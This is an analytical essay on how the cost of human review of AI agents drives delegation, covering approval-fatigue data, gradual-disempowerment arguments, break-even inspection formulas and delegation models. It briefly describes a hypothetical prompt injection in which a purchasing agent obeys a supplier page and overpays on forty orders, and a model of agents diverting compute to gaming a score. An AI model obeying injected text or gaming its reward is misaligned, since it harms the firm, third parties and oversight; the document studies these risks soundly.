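# The cost of human review and how AI reliability drives delegation

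## The claim that usefulness forces ever more delegation

AI agents are programs that pursue a goal by using other software to run commands, edit files, send messages and move money. Delegation means letting an agent carry out a task or an action in place of a person. Whoever delegates must decide how much of the agent's activity a person will still check. Human review is any such checking, whether before or after the agent acts. Its strictest form is the approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's approval before acting.

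Some researchers hold that the cost of review pushes people and firms to delegate more and more as AI systems improve, until people have little say left. Others expect errors, markets and regulators to stop this well before that point.

### Permission for every command

Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a small-scale example of the trade-off between human review and usefulness. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the agent's original default as purposefully conservative. Users had to approve every file write and shell command, so they couldn't start a large task and walk away.

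In August 2026, Anthropic published figures on human review to justify making auto mode the default in Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone proves little. A research vendor therefore ran a coding study with 1,053 paid testers and, once in each session, replaced an ordinary prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times, a detection rate (the share of an AI's errors that a reviewer notices) of 13.6%. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Such a decline over time spent watching for rare events is usually called vigilance decrement. Approval fatigue is the related habit of approving requests unread after many harmless ones.

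The testers worked in a practice environment with nothing of their own to lose, and someone guarding a company's live database might read more carefully. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic also sells a product that gets more attractive with fewer interruptions. Still, according to the same release, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. That rate is hard to attribute to laziness, and it suggests that people read requests carefully when they seem important.

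Anthropic then made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, an agent acts without asking a person to approve each action. An automated check screens each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible (such as deleting a database that has no backup) or aimed outside the user's own environment. Business users who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though they may have been keener users to begin with. Anthropic still tells people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

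### Capability and power

The new default changed how much the model could do to a user's files without a person's consent, but not the underlying model's abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) base their account of AI risk on this difference in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is its ability to modify its environment and is limited by its access and permissions.

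Narayanan and Kapoor draw the feared path to disaster as two arrows, one from rising capability to rising power and one from rising power to loss of control. People who worry about superintelligence tend to give up on blocking the first arrow. They work instead on alignment, the attempt to make an AI system's goals match human ones, so that even a very powerful system would behave well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capability will probably rise indefinitely, but they are sceptical of alignment and hope instead to keep capability from turning into power.

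A capable agent can have little autonomy in practice. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* points out that this is true of an agent with excellent benchmark scores if it must consult its user before each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) treats autonomy as a feature of a deployment, shaped by the model, the user's habits and the product's design. At the start of 2026, the longest one in a thousand of Claude Code's uninterrupted working stretches lasted about 45 minutes. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures elapsed time and the second measures task difficulty, but they fit Anthropic's reading that users granted less latitude than the model could handle.

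Narayanan and Kapoor add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI system cannot remove them by improving its own design. That seems right about a system acting alone. But people and firms control these limits and can lift them, which is where the objection applies.

### The objection, premise by premise

1. Human review is costly. It takes wages, and work stops while the agent waits.
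2. The benefit of review shrinks as reliability rises. Reliability is the share of actions of a given kind that a system gets right under working conditions.
3. Firms that drop review outcompete firms that keep it.
4. So authority passes to AI systems, task by task, without anyone choosing that outcome.

A thousand actions contain about a hundred errors at 90% reliability and about one at 99.9%, but reviewing them all costs the same. The break-even reliability lies somewhere in between, and above it, reviewing an action costs more than the errors it would catch. Better test scores do not guarantee that a system reaches that point. Kapoor, Narayanan and their coauthors propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability has lagged (summarised in Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

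Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that companies with strict human oversight would probably be at a significant disadvantage against companies willing to cede substantial control, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Their reasons go beyond the reviewer's wage. Firms can copy AI labour for the price of computing, while human expertise takes years to train. Human labour is subject to taxes and safety rules that mostly don't apply to AI labour. And once firms expect to automate a skill, they stop paying people to learn it. The argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in capability or on AIs conspiring. However, Kulveit and colleagues reason from incentives here and cite no firm that lost its market by checking too much. They cite the AI researcher Paul Christiano, writing in 2019, for the related worry that AI labour will be too fast,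 large and complex for people to oversee.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the AI is reliable. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, while the cost of verifying the result hardly falls because it depends on human time. Some work therefore becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Deploying unverified systems for that work becomes "privately rational", since the firm keeps the gain and society carries the risk. They call the present arrangement, with a human in the loop, dynamically unstable. They also expect the supply of competent reviewers to shrink, because firms are automating the junior jobs in which people learn to judge the work.

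This version of the claim affects how to interpret any evidence that review is declining. A firm may stop checking its agent's work because the agent is nearly always right or because it cannot afford to find out whether it is, and a log of approvals would look the same in either case.

The most recent version of this claim is about AI companies themselves. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) argue that human steps become bottlenecks once machines do everything around them. This follows from Amdahl's law, under which a slow stage limits the speed of the whole process, however fast the other stages get. Suppose a job takes eight hours of machine work and two of human checking. Removing the checks makes the job 1.25 times as fast. If better AI then cuts the machine work to one hour, removing the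 checks makes the job three times as fast. So the pressure to drop review grows as agents speed up, even if their reliability stays the same.

Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic estimate that Claude sessions at the company spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input. Little is lost when a session sits idle if its user is busy with five others, so the figure overstates the loss. They also calculate from Anthropic's reporting that automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people read about 50 of those. They say humans still mostly set research direction and approve model releases, but they expect competition to reduce that role too.

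*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026), a legal analysis, gives reason to doubt that law would preserve human review where markets do not. It argues that if AI tools outperform human tax specialists, company directors could probably meet their duties without adding a human check. The paper argues that human oversight will last only as long as people remain competitive at monitoring, and it describes the erosion of that oversight as "just a matter of time".

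### Narayanan and Kapoor's answer

Narayanan and Kapoor agree with their critics about much of this. They write that requiring a person to approve every AI decision removes most of the benefit of automation, and that either the person ends up rubber-stamping the decisions or a less safe competitor wins.

They disagree about what follows. Narayanan and Kapoor regard approval of every action as one extreme of oversight. At the other extreme is alignment, which leaves safety decisions to the AI itself. Between the two they find many controls that engineers already use. Auditors can assess a system before and during its deployment. Monitoring can bring in a person when behaviour departs from what operators expect. Circuit breakers halt a system that crosses a safety threshold, and the security rule of "least privilege" gives it only the access its task needs. Designers can also make actions reversible.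 Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human jobs to consist of this kind of control and of specifying what the AI should do, much as factory workers moved from manual labour to running and monitoring machines.

They acknowledge that letting AI handle larger tasks from end to end will be "an ever-present temptation". But doing so makes systems less legible and harder to control, which raises the risk of accidents, and they expect that risk to be "a natural check against ceding too much control". They attribute most of this check to market forces, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business.

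Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, and Cruise, which deployed more aggressively, was heading for closure in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that safety caused much of the difference. They may be right, but Cruise fell behind largely because a regulator took away its licence, so the example supports markets that a regulator oversees.

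That is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's position, since they call for regulation themselves. They note that races to the bottom on safety have been common in industries such as steamboats, mining and meatpacking, because firms could push the costs of accidents onto others. The races ended when regulation made firms bear those costs. They also limit their optimism. They exclude military AI, which involves classified capabilities and has its own dynamics, and they allow that a single company could be so large that its eventual bankruptcy would be no consolation. In their 2025 guide, they concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Narayanan (2026) repeats this condition in *What will be left for us to work on?*

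The weak point in this answer is the natural check, which relies on errors to discourage careless delegation. As agents become more reliable, they make fewer errors and the check weakens. A careless firm will suffer within days if its agent fails one time in ten, but it may benefit from the same carelessness for years before an expensive failure if the agent fails once in a hundred thousand actions. The check is therefore strongest for the systems that nobody is tempted to trust. For the answer to hold at high reliability, rare failures must be expensive enough to deter carelessness, and the firm that caused them must bear the loss.

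Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, examines that second condition in theory. In this model from the Bank for International Settlements, a firm's AI agent splits its computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns it a score, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Market prices restrain this diversion. When agents divert more capacity, firms want less labour and wages fall. The remaining useful AI work then becomes more profitable at the margin, and the agent, which also values profit, diverts less. But diversion also raises the chance of a loss that hits every firm. This risk lowers the expected return on useful work but doesn't affect the agent's score, so the restraint weakens, and the economy can settle at either low or high diversion. Parameter values that Pinter elicited from leading AI models point to the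 low outcome, but this is thin evidence. A more telling result is that a small coordinated shift of spending from AI capacity to verification can leave people better off. Prices alone will not bring about this shift, because each firm takes the shared risk as given.

*Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) proposes a firmer limit on delegation, with autonomy leveling off at whatever an institution can verify, and at a lower level for high-stakes financial tasks. A bank that cannot trust an agent's explanations might, for instance, require a person's approval before the agent closes a money-laundering alert. But this limit concerns what firms can defend, and they sometimes go beyond that. The paper also adds a corollary that supports the case for more delegation. Running a highly autonomous system without real review erodes the staff's ability to verify, so the limit could move.

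### Approval as weak protection

Advocates of a third position would also give up on approving each action, but because they think it never protected much. Two of them sell coding agents. In February 2026 Anthropic warned policymakers that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and said the important thing is whether a person can step in when it matters. Gomes and McPeak, writing for the rival tool Cursor in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, observe that people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. Both companies gain from fewer prompts, but researchers with no agent to sell agree with them.

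For *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents. They find that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review everything, and that a pause button or an approval prompt gives only the appearance of supervision when the user cannot tell what the agent has done. Highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee than poor ones, because users grow complacent. Unlike the vendors, Passi and Singh argue that the companies that build and deploy agents should provide inspectable records, audit rights, and staff with the time and authority to intervene, because users who keep formal responsibility without real control end up taking the blame.

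Those measures cost money too. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the labour of checking moves to other stages: someone has to set the agent's authority beforehand, keep evidence during the run, and validate and repair afterwards. The paper recommends concentrating human attention on consequential changes that are hard to reverse. Sampling audits and automated checks stay worthwhile at higher reliability if they cost less per error caught than approval does. But a firm under pressure can cut an audit budget as easily as an approval step, and the third position offers no particular way to prevent that.

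### Which evidence bears on which premise

Measuring reviewers' time and pay can show whether review is costly, and for which tasks. Whether its benefit shrinks depends on how often the system errs and how many of those errors a person notices. Economists can model the consequences of the error rate, including whether delegation should rise gradually or jump, but only experiments on human monitors can show what share of errors people notice.

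The competitive premise is harder to test. Researchers can use records from deployed agents to see whether people remove approval steps, but can learn little from them about whether competition forced the change. The history of lift operators, telephonists and flight crews covers whole industries over decades, but the machines involved were much simpler. Trials of checks that take less human effort would help test Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that people can keep control after they stop approving each action. The best evidence on the natural check they describe would come from cases where errors are expensive or irreversible, and from how courts and insurers respond.

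Anthropic decided to change its default in August 2026 and published its reasons, which contradicts the idea that nobody chooses the outcome. However, new users who never opened the settings menu did not make that choice themselves.

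## When checking an AI's work costs more than it saves

A little algebra gives the break-even reliability for a given task and shows how much it depends on other factors, such as how attentive the reviewer is and who bears the consequences of a mistake.

### The break-even rule

Suppose an agent gets a share *e* of its actions wrong, and a person reviews every action at a cost of *c* each. The reviewer notices a share *d* of the errors (the detection rate), and each missed error costs *L*. A review saves money only when the action is wrong and the reviewer notices, so on average it saves *e* × *d* × *L*. Review saves more than it costs if that product is greater than *c*. The break-even error rate is *c* / (*d* × *L*), and the break-even reliability is 1 minus that.

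Suppose a reviewer costs $60 an hour and spends three minutes on each action, so *c* is $3. The reviewer catches 80% of errors, and an uncaught error costs $500. If the agent is 90% reliable, each review saves $40 on average. At 99% it saves $4, which still covers the cost. At 99.9% it saves 40 cents, so the firm loses $2.60 on each review. The table gives the break-even point for this case and two variations.

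| Review cost | Detection rate | Loss per uncaught error | Break-even error rate | Break-even reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 80% | $500 | 0.75% | 99.25% |
| $3 | 80% | $500,000 | 0.00075% | 99.99925% |
| $3 | 15% | $500 | 4% | 96% |

With the larger loss, review saves more than it costs until the agent makes fewer than one error in about 133,000 actions. If an agent reformats documents and sends payments equally reliably, reviewing the documents might cost more than it saves while reviewing the payments still saves far more than it costs. One reliability figure for the whole agent is therefore not enough to decide how much of its work to review.

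When reviewers catch fewer errors, review stops being worth its cost at a lower level of agent reliability. The 15% detection rate in the table is close to the overall rate for Anthropic's paid testers, whose rate fell from about 17% to about 5% over a session. If a review costs $3 and an uncaught error costs $500, that fall lowers the break-even reliability from 96.5% to 88%. A firm whose agent is 98% reliable would be right to scrap such a review, which saves at most $1.70 on average. But a reviewer who caught 80% of the errors would save the firm an average of $8 per review, so improving the review may be the better option.

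Whether review is worth its cost also depends on whether a person checks each action or the finished task. At 99.25% reliability, a task of a hundred actions contains 0.75 errors on average. Approving all hundred actions costs $300 and saves $300, so the firm breaks even. If reviewing the finished task once costs $30, that review only needs to catch 8% of the errors to pay for itself. A firm can therefore be right to stop approving individual actions but still review the results, provided it can still undo the damage by then.

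### An older rule for factory parts

In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the statistician W. Edwards Deming considered a factory that must decide whether to inspect the parts it buys. Inspecting a part costs *k*₁. If a bad part goes into a product, taking the product apart, repairing it and testing it again costs *k*₂. Deming's rule is to inspect every part if the share of bad ones is above *k*₁/*k*₂ and none if it is below. This is the break-even rule for an inspector who catches every bad part, since *c* / (*d* × *L*) becomes *c*/*L* when *d* is 1.

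The cheapest policy is to inspect either every part or none. If the factory inspects a fraction *f* of its parts and a share *p* of them are bad, the average cost per part is *f* × *k*₁ + (1 − *f*) × *p* × *k*₂. This cost is a straight line in *f*, so its lowest point is at one end. Inspecting half the parts therefore costs more than the better of the two extremes, except at break-even, where every policy costs the same. The same reasoning holds for an imperfect inspector, who changes the line's slope but leaves it straight.

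One of Deming's examples is a television manufacturer that tested every integrated circuit it bought, at 30 cents each. Replacing a bad circuit at the end of the line cost $30, so testing would have broken even if 1% of circuits were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%. The tests wasted 29.6 cents per circuit, or $17.76 on a set with 60 circuits, which was nearly a tenth of the cost of making the set. The engineer in charge learned this only when he saw the calculation. A firm can therefore keep paying for useless review for some time, and costs can drive out review only if someone at the firm does the calculation or a competitor already has.

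In a contrasting example from the Irving Trust Company, a New York bank, checking a transaction cost 25 cents and correcting an error later cost $500, so the break-even rate was one error in 2,000 transactions. The department made at least one in 1,000, so Deming concluded that the bank should check everything. He noted that checkers find only half of such errors, or two-thirds at best, but left this out of his formula. If checkers find only half, the break-even rate rises to one in 1,000, and at the department's lowest error rate, checking costs as much as it saves. Deming recommended having two people do critical work separately and a machine compare the results. This catches far more errors, but the bank pays for the work twice.

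The rule holds only under certain conditions, and SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) lists four: the calculation covers one kind of part, the firm tests the final product before shipping it, a bad part always makes the product fail that test while a good part never does, and replacements are available. AI agents' work often doesn't meet the conditions about testing. Some software errors pass programmers' tests, and a false statement in an email to a customer may get no further test.

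The cost of an error, *L*, is hard to estimate when the error escapes. Deming conceded that repairs are a small part of the cost once a faulty product reaches a customer, and that nobody can estimate the business lost to unhappy customers. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (Baudin, 2017) calls the formula "logically unimpeachable" but also finds the cost of accepting a bad part hard to estimate, because most of it is damage to the firm's reputation. If a firm using AI agents cannot tell whether an error costs $500 or $5,000, it cannot tell whether the break-even reliability is 99.25% or 99.925%, and the second figure allows only a tenth as many errors.

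### Knowing the error rate

The rule also requires a stable error rate. Deming assumed a process in "statistical control", where the share of bad parts varies only by chance around a known average. Emmanuel Papadakis, who worked on inspection technology in manufacturing, compared the rule with several factory cases and found that practice followed it, and that inspecting everything saved money where the rule called for it. The hope was that each factory would improve its process until it could stop inspecting, but in several cases full inspection remained necessary indefinitely. The claim that delegation will keep rising likewise assumes that reliability will eventually pass the break-even point for each task, but for some tasks it may not.

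An AI agent's error rate may be less stable than a factory's. It depends on the task and the inputs, and a new version of the underlying model is in effect a new supplier. Deming called quality that swings unpredictably to either side of break-even a "state of chaos", and for that case he recommended rules from Joyce Orsini's 1982 doctoral thesis. The rules call for inspecting everything if a missed defect costs at least a thousand times as much as an inspection, and nothing if it costs less than ten times as much. In between, they call for testing 200 items from each batch and inspecting the rest if even one is bad. If reviewing an unpredictable agent's action costs $3, these rules call for reviewing every action where a mistake could cost $500,000 and a sample of those where it could cost $500.

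Deming also warned firms against adopting "no inspection" without knowing the quality of their incoming material. He thought even a factory that has stopped inspecting should check incoming material occasionally. Near the break-even point, he would inspect everything, because this costs about the same as inspecting nothing and yields information faster. SPC for Excel gives the same warning.

The break-even rule implies what that information costs. Suppose a firm wants to be 95% confident that its agent has passed the break-even point before it stops reviewing. An agent exactly at that point makes an error with probability *c*/*L* on each action, so it would get through about 3*L*/*c* reviews without an error only one time in twenty. A clean run of that length is therefore reasonable evidence that the agent is more reliable than that. Each review costs *c*, so the whole run costs about 3*L*.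 At $3 a review, that means 500 reviews and $1,500 for $500 errors, which is trivial for most firms. For $500,000 errors, it means half a million reviews and $1.5 million, and the firm may have to start again with each new model version. Where errors are most expensive, a firm might well have an agent reliable enough to leave alone and be unable to show it. Or it might stop reviewing without knowing whether the agent is reliable enough, which is what worries Catalini, Hui and Wu.

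Partial checking does little to prevent errors when reliability is already very high. Baudin gives the example of a supplier that has delivered three bad parts in a million and now sends a batch of 1,000. The probability that the batch has no bad parts is 99.6%, and inspecting 510 of the parts raises it only to 99.8%. Baudin would rather build simple checks into the production line. If a bad part turned up, the firm would take it as a sign that the supplier's process had changed and inspect every part until the supplier had fixed the process.

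### Errors that spread

The all-or-nothing result assumes that an error does the same damage however many other actions go unreviewed. This is a reasonable assumption for integrated circuits, but less so for an agent that acts on its own earlier output.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an agent that reorders supplies for a manufacturer. One supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent complies and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have placed one bad order.

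Their model of this is a small change to the inspection formula. Let *a* be the share of actions that nobody reviews, *h* the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and *β* a measure of how strongly errors spread. The average cost per action is

*T*(*a*) = *c*(1 − *a*) + *h* × *a*(1 + *βa*).

The first term is spending on review, and the second is harm. If *β* is zero, errors don't spread, and the firm should again review everything or nothing. If *β* is positive, each further unreviewed action does more harm than the last because it can build on more unreviewed work. The cheapest policy is then to leave a share (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*) of actions unreviewed, if that number is between 0 and 1.

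With *h* at 0.3*c* and *β* at 1.5, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 0.78. The firm still reviews about a fifth of the actions, even though a review costs more than three times the basic harm it prevents. If *h* is 0.8*c*, the best unreviewed share is 0.08, so the firm reviews almost everything. If *h* exceeds *c*, the firm should review every action.

The model is conceptual, and Darapaneni and colleagues say that nobody has estimated its parameters. They list harm per unreviewed action and the rate of spread among the quantities researchers most need to measure. The model also assumes that a reviewed action does no harm, which the detection rates above contradict.

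Even if the model is right, the spread of errors gives firms only a limited reason to keep reviewing. In the example with 0.78, the best policy costs 0.728*c* per action and dropping review altogether costs 0.75*c*, so keeping reviewers saves only 3%. Darapaneni and colleagues write that some autonomy pays but full autonomy doesn't when harm is below the cost of review, but by their own formula full autonomy is the best policy once *h* falls below *c*/(1 + 2*β*), which is a quarter of *c* when *β* is 1.5. At that *β*, with $3 reviews, $500 errors and a perfect reviewer, delegation would start at 99.4% reliability and be complete at 99.85%. If errors didn't spread, the firm would switch from full review to none at 99.4%. The spread of errors therefore makes the switch gradual and delays the end of review, but it doesn't prevent it unless the spread gets worse as agents take on more.

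The problem might get worse, since agents increasingly hand work to other agents. Darapaneni and colleagues assume that each hand-over loses 3% of what the user intended, and calculate that a chain of five agents would then lose about 14% and a chain of ten about 26%.

A related problem is that a process can be automatic in most steps and still need people in most cases. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026) examined this in *The Stochastic Gap*, using a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 cases from order to payment. Their formula assigns a higher cost to a decision that goes to a person than to one the agent makes alone, and adds a penalty for each error the agent makes unsupervised. Under their rule, a step goes to a person if the situation is rare in the records, if the next step is hard to predict, or if a lot of money is involved. At one setting, 72.2% of steps could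 run without a person, but only 49.6% of cases could do so from start to finish. At a stricter setting, the figures were 53.3% and 7.1%.

No AI agent produced these records, so the percentages describe the purchasing process and could differ elsewhere. The gap between steps and cases still affects what a firm gains by relaxing review. Each approval it removes saves the reviewer's wages for that step, but the case has to wait for a person if even one approval remains.

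### Waiting for the reviewer

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours, and checking an AI system's version takes one hour. A system that works ten times as fast as the person needs one hour, so the job takes two hours with review, a fivefold gain. A system a hundred times as fast needs six minutes, so the job takes an hour and six minutes, a gain of about ninefold. Review now takes up about 91% of the total time, up from half. As long as review takes an hour, the gain can't exceed tenfold, however fast the system gets.

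Removing the check would halve the time the job takes with the slower system and make the job eleven times as fast with the faster one. The maximum speedup with checking depends on the assumption that checking takes one-tenth as long as doing the work by hand. If it took half as long, no system could more than double the speed.

Amdahl's law also limits the speedup in work where generation is only a small part of the job. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), an analysis of AI in hardware design, considers a project in which generating the design takes 20% of the time. Making that stage 20 times as fast speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.235, and an infinitely fast generator would reach 1.25. The paper adds that real projects don't run strictly in sequence, so engineers can shorten the wait by checking one part while the AI system generates the next. But a faster generator saves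 no time if its output was already waiting for a mandatory review.

In the break-even rule, the review cost *c* includes the cost of waiting. If a three-minute review also costs the firm $3 in delayed output, *c* doubles to $6. If an error costs $500, this lowers the break-even reliability from 99.25% to 98.5%. As agents get faster, each minute of delay costs more, which lowers the break-even reliability further.

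Waiting matters less when people have other work to do. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) treats human thinking about the unfamiliar parts of a task as the step that can't be done in parallel, so adding agents doesn't remove the delay. But it also points to Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law, under which people use extra computing power to do more work in the same time. A person who can't finish one job any sooner may still be able to supervise several routine ones at once.

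### One person, many agents

Robotics researchers have a formula for how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot keeps working acceptably with nobody attending to it. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person must then spend on it. The number of robots that one person can run, which they call fan-out, is

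fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort.

If an AI agent runs for 27 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention, one person can supervise (27 + 3)/3 = 10 such agents. If the agent could run for 57 minutes, one person could supervise 20. Keeping the run at 27 minutes but halving the attention to a minute and a half would let one person supervise 19.

Ten is an upper limit. It leaves the supervisor no spare time, so whenever two agents need attention at once, one has to wait. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. If that raised the effort from 3 minutes to 5, fan-out would fall to 6.4. Extra robots also don't help once the task has no work for them, as when a search has only two targets.

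Interaction time includes thinking, which is hard to measure directly, so Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, calculate it from how long robots stay active and how many a person can run. Crandall and Cummings (2007) limit their analysis of robot teams to robots that perform independent tasks. Ten agents editing the same program don't meet that condition, since a change by one can spoil the work of another.

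Fan-out lowers the cost of review. When the supervisor has other agents to attend to, the firm no longer pays that person to wait, and the cost of a review falls back to three minutes of wages. At $60 an hour, supervising ten agents costs $6 an hour for each. But firms also have a new reason to remove approval steps, because doing so increases fan-out. An agent that must ask before every command has a neglect time of seconds, however capable it is. If it is allowed to run unattended for half an hour, the same person can supervise ten of them, and the firm gets that increase by changing a setting, without improving the model.

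### Whose loss counts

The value of *L* depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose an uncaught error costs $5,000 in total, of which the firm bears $500 and its customers or strangers bear the rest. The firm's break-even reliability is 99.25%, as before, but it rises to 99.925% when everyone's losses are counted. If the agent is 99.5% reliable, a $3 review prevents an average of $2 in losses to the firm and $20 in losses overall. The firm drops the review because, counting only its own losses, the review costs more than it saves.

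This is the "privately rational" deployment that Catalini and colleagues describe, and it doesn't require anyone to be careless or misjudge the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues call the harm to others an externality of action. In their example, a purchasing agent favours one supplier. The rival loses sales, and workers face more risk if the goods affect safety, though neither had a say in the decision to delegate.

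A manager who would be blamed for a failure, and who gains little from faster work, may give the failure more weight than the firm's loss justifies and keep a review that costs the firm more than it saves. This may slow delegation in large organisations for a while, though a competitor with fewer such managers would have lower costs.

Making firms liable for the whole loss would raise *L* to $5,000 in this example and keep the review in place up to 99.925%. That requires tracing the loss to the firm's agent. In the purchasing case, Darapaneni and colleagues count five joint causes: the supplier's page, the retrieval system that let it in, the model that followed it, the authority to place orders, and the monthly review that let the orders repeat. Nobody can divide the blame among them without a record of what the agent read and did.

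## Models in which delegation jumps once reliability is high enough

Under the break-even rule, a firm should switch from reviewing every action to reviewing none at a single level of reliability. In real work, one step feeds into the next, and the person who checks the work often isn't the one who bears the consequences of mistakes. Economists and computer scientists have built models with these complications, and delegation still jumps in several of them. These models differ in what causes the jump and whether it is a good thing.

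### Goods that arrive before the order

The idea is older than today's AI agents. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2017), in *How AI Could Change Amazon*, imagine the retailer gradually increasing the accuracy of its recommendations. At the time, they bought about one in twenty of the items Amazon recommended to them. If Amazon had shipped those items unasked, the three would have returned 95% of them, and handling the returns would have cost more than the extra sales brought in. Above some level of accuracy, the extra sales would exceed the cost of returns. Amazon would then ship first, let customers choose at home what to keep, and perhaps send trucks each week to collect the rest.

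Suppose each item a customer keeps brings $10 of extra profit and each return costs $5. Shipping in advance loses $4.25 per item at 5% accuracy and breaks even at 33%. The customer still approves every purchase, but only after delivery, which is possible because items can be returned.

The whole business switches at once because the example uses one accuracy figure for every item. A retailer could instead start advance shipping with the items it is surest about, such as the dog food a customer buys every month, and add others as its predictions improve. But a fleet of trucks needs a large volume of parcels to pay for itself, which is a reason not to expand slowly.

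Agrawal and colleagues add that Amazon might switch before it was profitable to do so, because shipping early would yield data that would improve the predictions, and better predictions would attract more customers. A company that trains its agents on records of their own work has a similar reason to delegate before the break-even point.

Some sellers already run subscriptions on this plan. *Predictive Analytics and Ship-Then-Shop Subscription* models such a seller. As its predictions improve, the seller first lowers its subscription fee and raises its product prices. More of its income then depends on customers keeping the goods, so it carries more of the risk of a bad prediction.

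### One check at the end of a chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a firm whose product requires a fixed sequence of steps. A step is manual if a person does it, augmented if the AI does it and a person checks the result, and automated if the AI passes the result unchecked to its own next step. A chain is a run of automated steps that ends in an augmented one. For example, an AI system might fetch data, analyse it and draft a report, while a data scientist checks only the report.

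Let *t* be the time a person needs to prompt the AI and check the final result once, and let *q*ᵢ be the probability that the AI gets step *i* right. An attempt succeeds only if every step does. If it fails, the person sends it back and the AI tries again until it succeeds. The average number of attempts is one divided by the probability of success, so the expected human time is

*t* / (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ).

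This model doesn't count the AI's own time as an expense, so the only drawback of adding a step to a chain is that the whole attempt becomes less likely to succeed.

Demirer and colleagues illustrate this with three steps. The last column gives the expected cost if the AI does the step and a person checks it separately.

| Step | Time by hand | Time per check | AI success rate | Expected time with its own check |
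|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm decides on each step separately, a person does the first two and the AI does the third, for a total of 35.4 units. If the AI does all three and a person checks only the end, an attempt succeeds 25.7% of the time, so the job takes about 3.9 attempts at 4 units each, or 15.6 units. The AI takes over the second step even though it fails at it 70% of the time and a person working alone would be quicker. Most of the saving comes from the first step, which takes a person 25 units to do or to check but needs no human time inside a chain. A firm may therefore delegate a step for reasons largely unrelated to how well the AI performs it.

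### Why identical steps give no jump

Now suppose that every step is alike, with the same success rate *q* and the same checking time *t*. A run of *n* steps between checks costs *t*/*q*ⁿ, or *t*/(*nq*ⁿ) per step. Longer runs spread each check over more steps but fail more often. The cost per step is lowest where *nq*ⁿ is highest. Its logarithm is ln *n* + *n* ln *q*, and setting the derivative, 1/*n* + ln *q*, to zero gives

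*n* = −1/ln *q*.

The cheapest run is about 9 steps long at 90% reliability, 99 at 99% and 999 at 99.9%. When *q* is close to 1, the run's length is roughly one divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate roughly doubles the length. Delegation rises steeply as reliability approaches 100%, with the move from 98% to 99% adding about 50 steps, but it doesn't jump at any particular level.

At the cheapest length, the whole run has a 1/*e* chance, or about 37%, of being right, however good the AI is at each step. A better AI leads the firm to set longer runs, so the person still rejects nearly two attempts in three.

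Even when all steps are identical, delegation jumps once, when the firm first adopts AI. If a check takes as long as doing a step by hand, the firm uses no AI below about 69% reliability, and at that threshold it starts by delegating three steps in a row.

### Uneven steps and fixed workflows

Delegation can jump further when the steps of a job differ in difficulty. Demirer and colleagues model a two-step job and raise the AI's general quality from 0 to 1. The AI's success rate equals its quality on the easy step and its quality raised to the eleventh power on the hard step. Below a quality of 0.50, the firm uses no AI. Between 0.50 and about 0.92, the AI does the easy step and a person checks it. Above 0.92, the AI does both steps and a person checks only the final output, even though at this second threshold the AI still fails at the hard step more than half the time.

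At the threshold, both arrangements cost the firm about 10.3 units, so a firm that is slow to reorganise loses almost nothing at first. Another 0.01 of AI quality saves about 0.05 units just below the threshold, but about 1.25 just above it. The incentive to reorganise therefore grows as AI quality rises past the threshold, and firms with different costs of reorganising would switch at different times.

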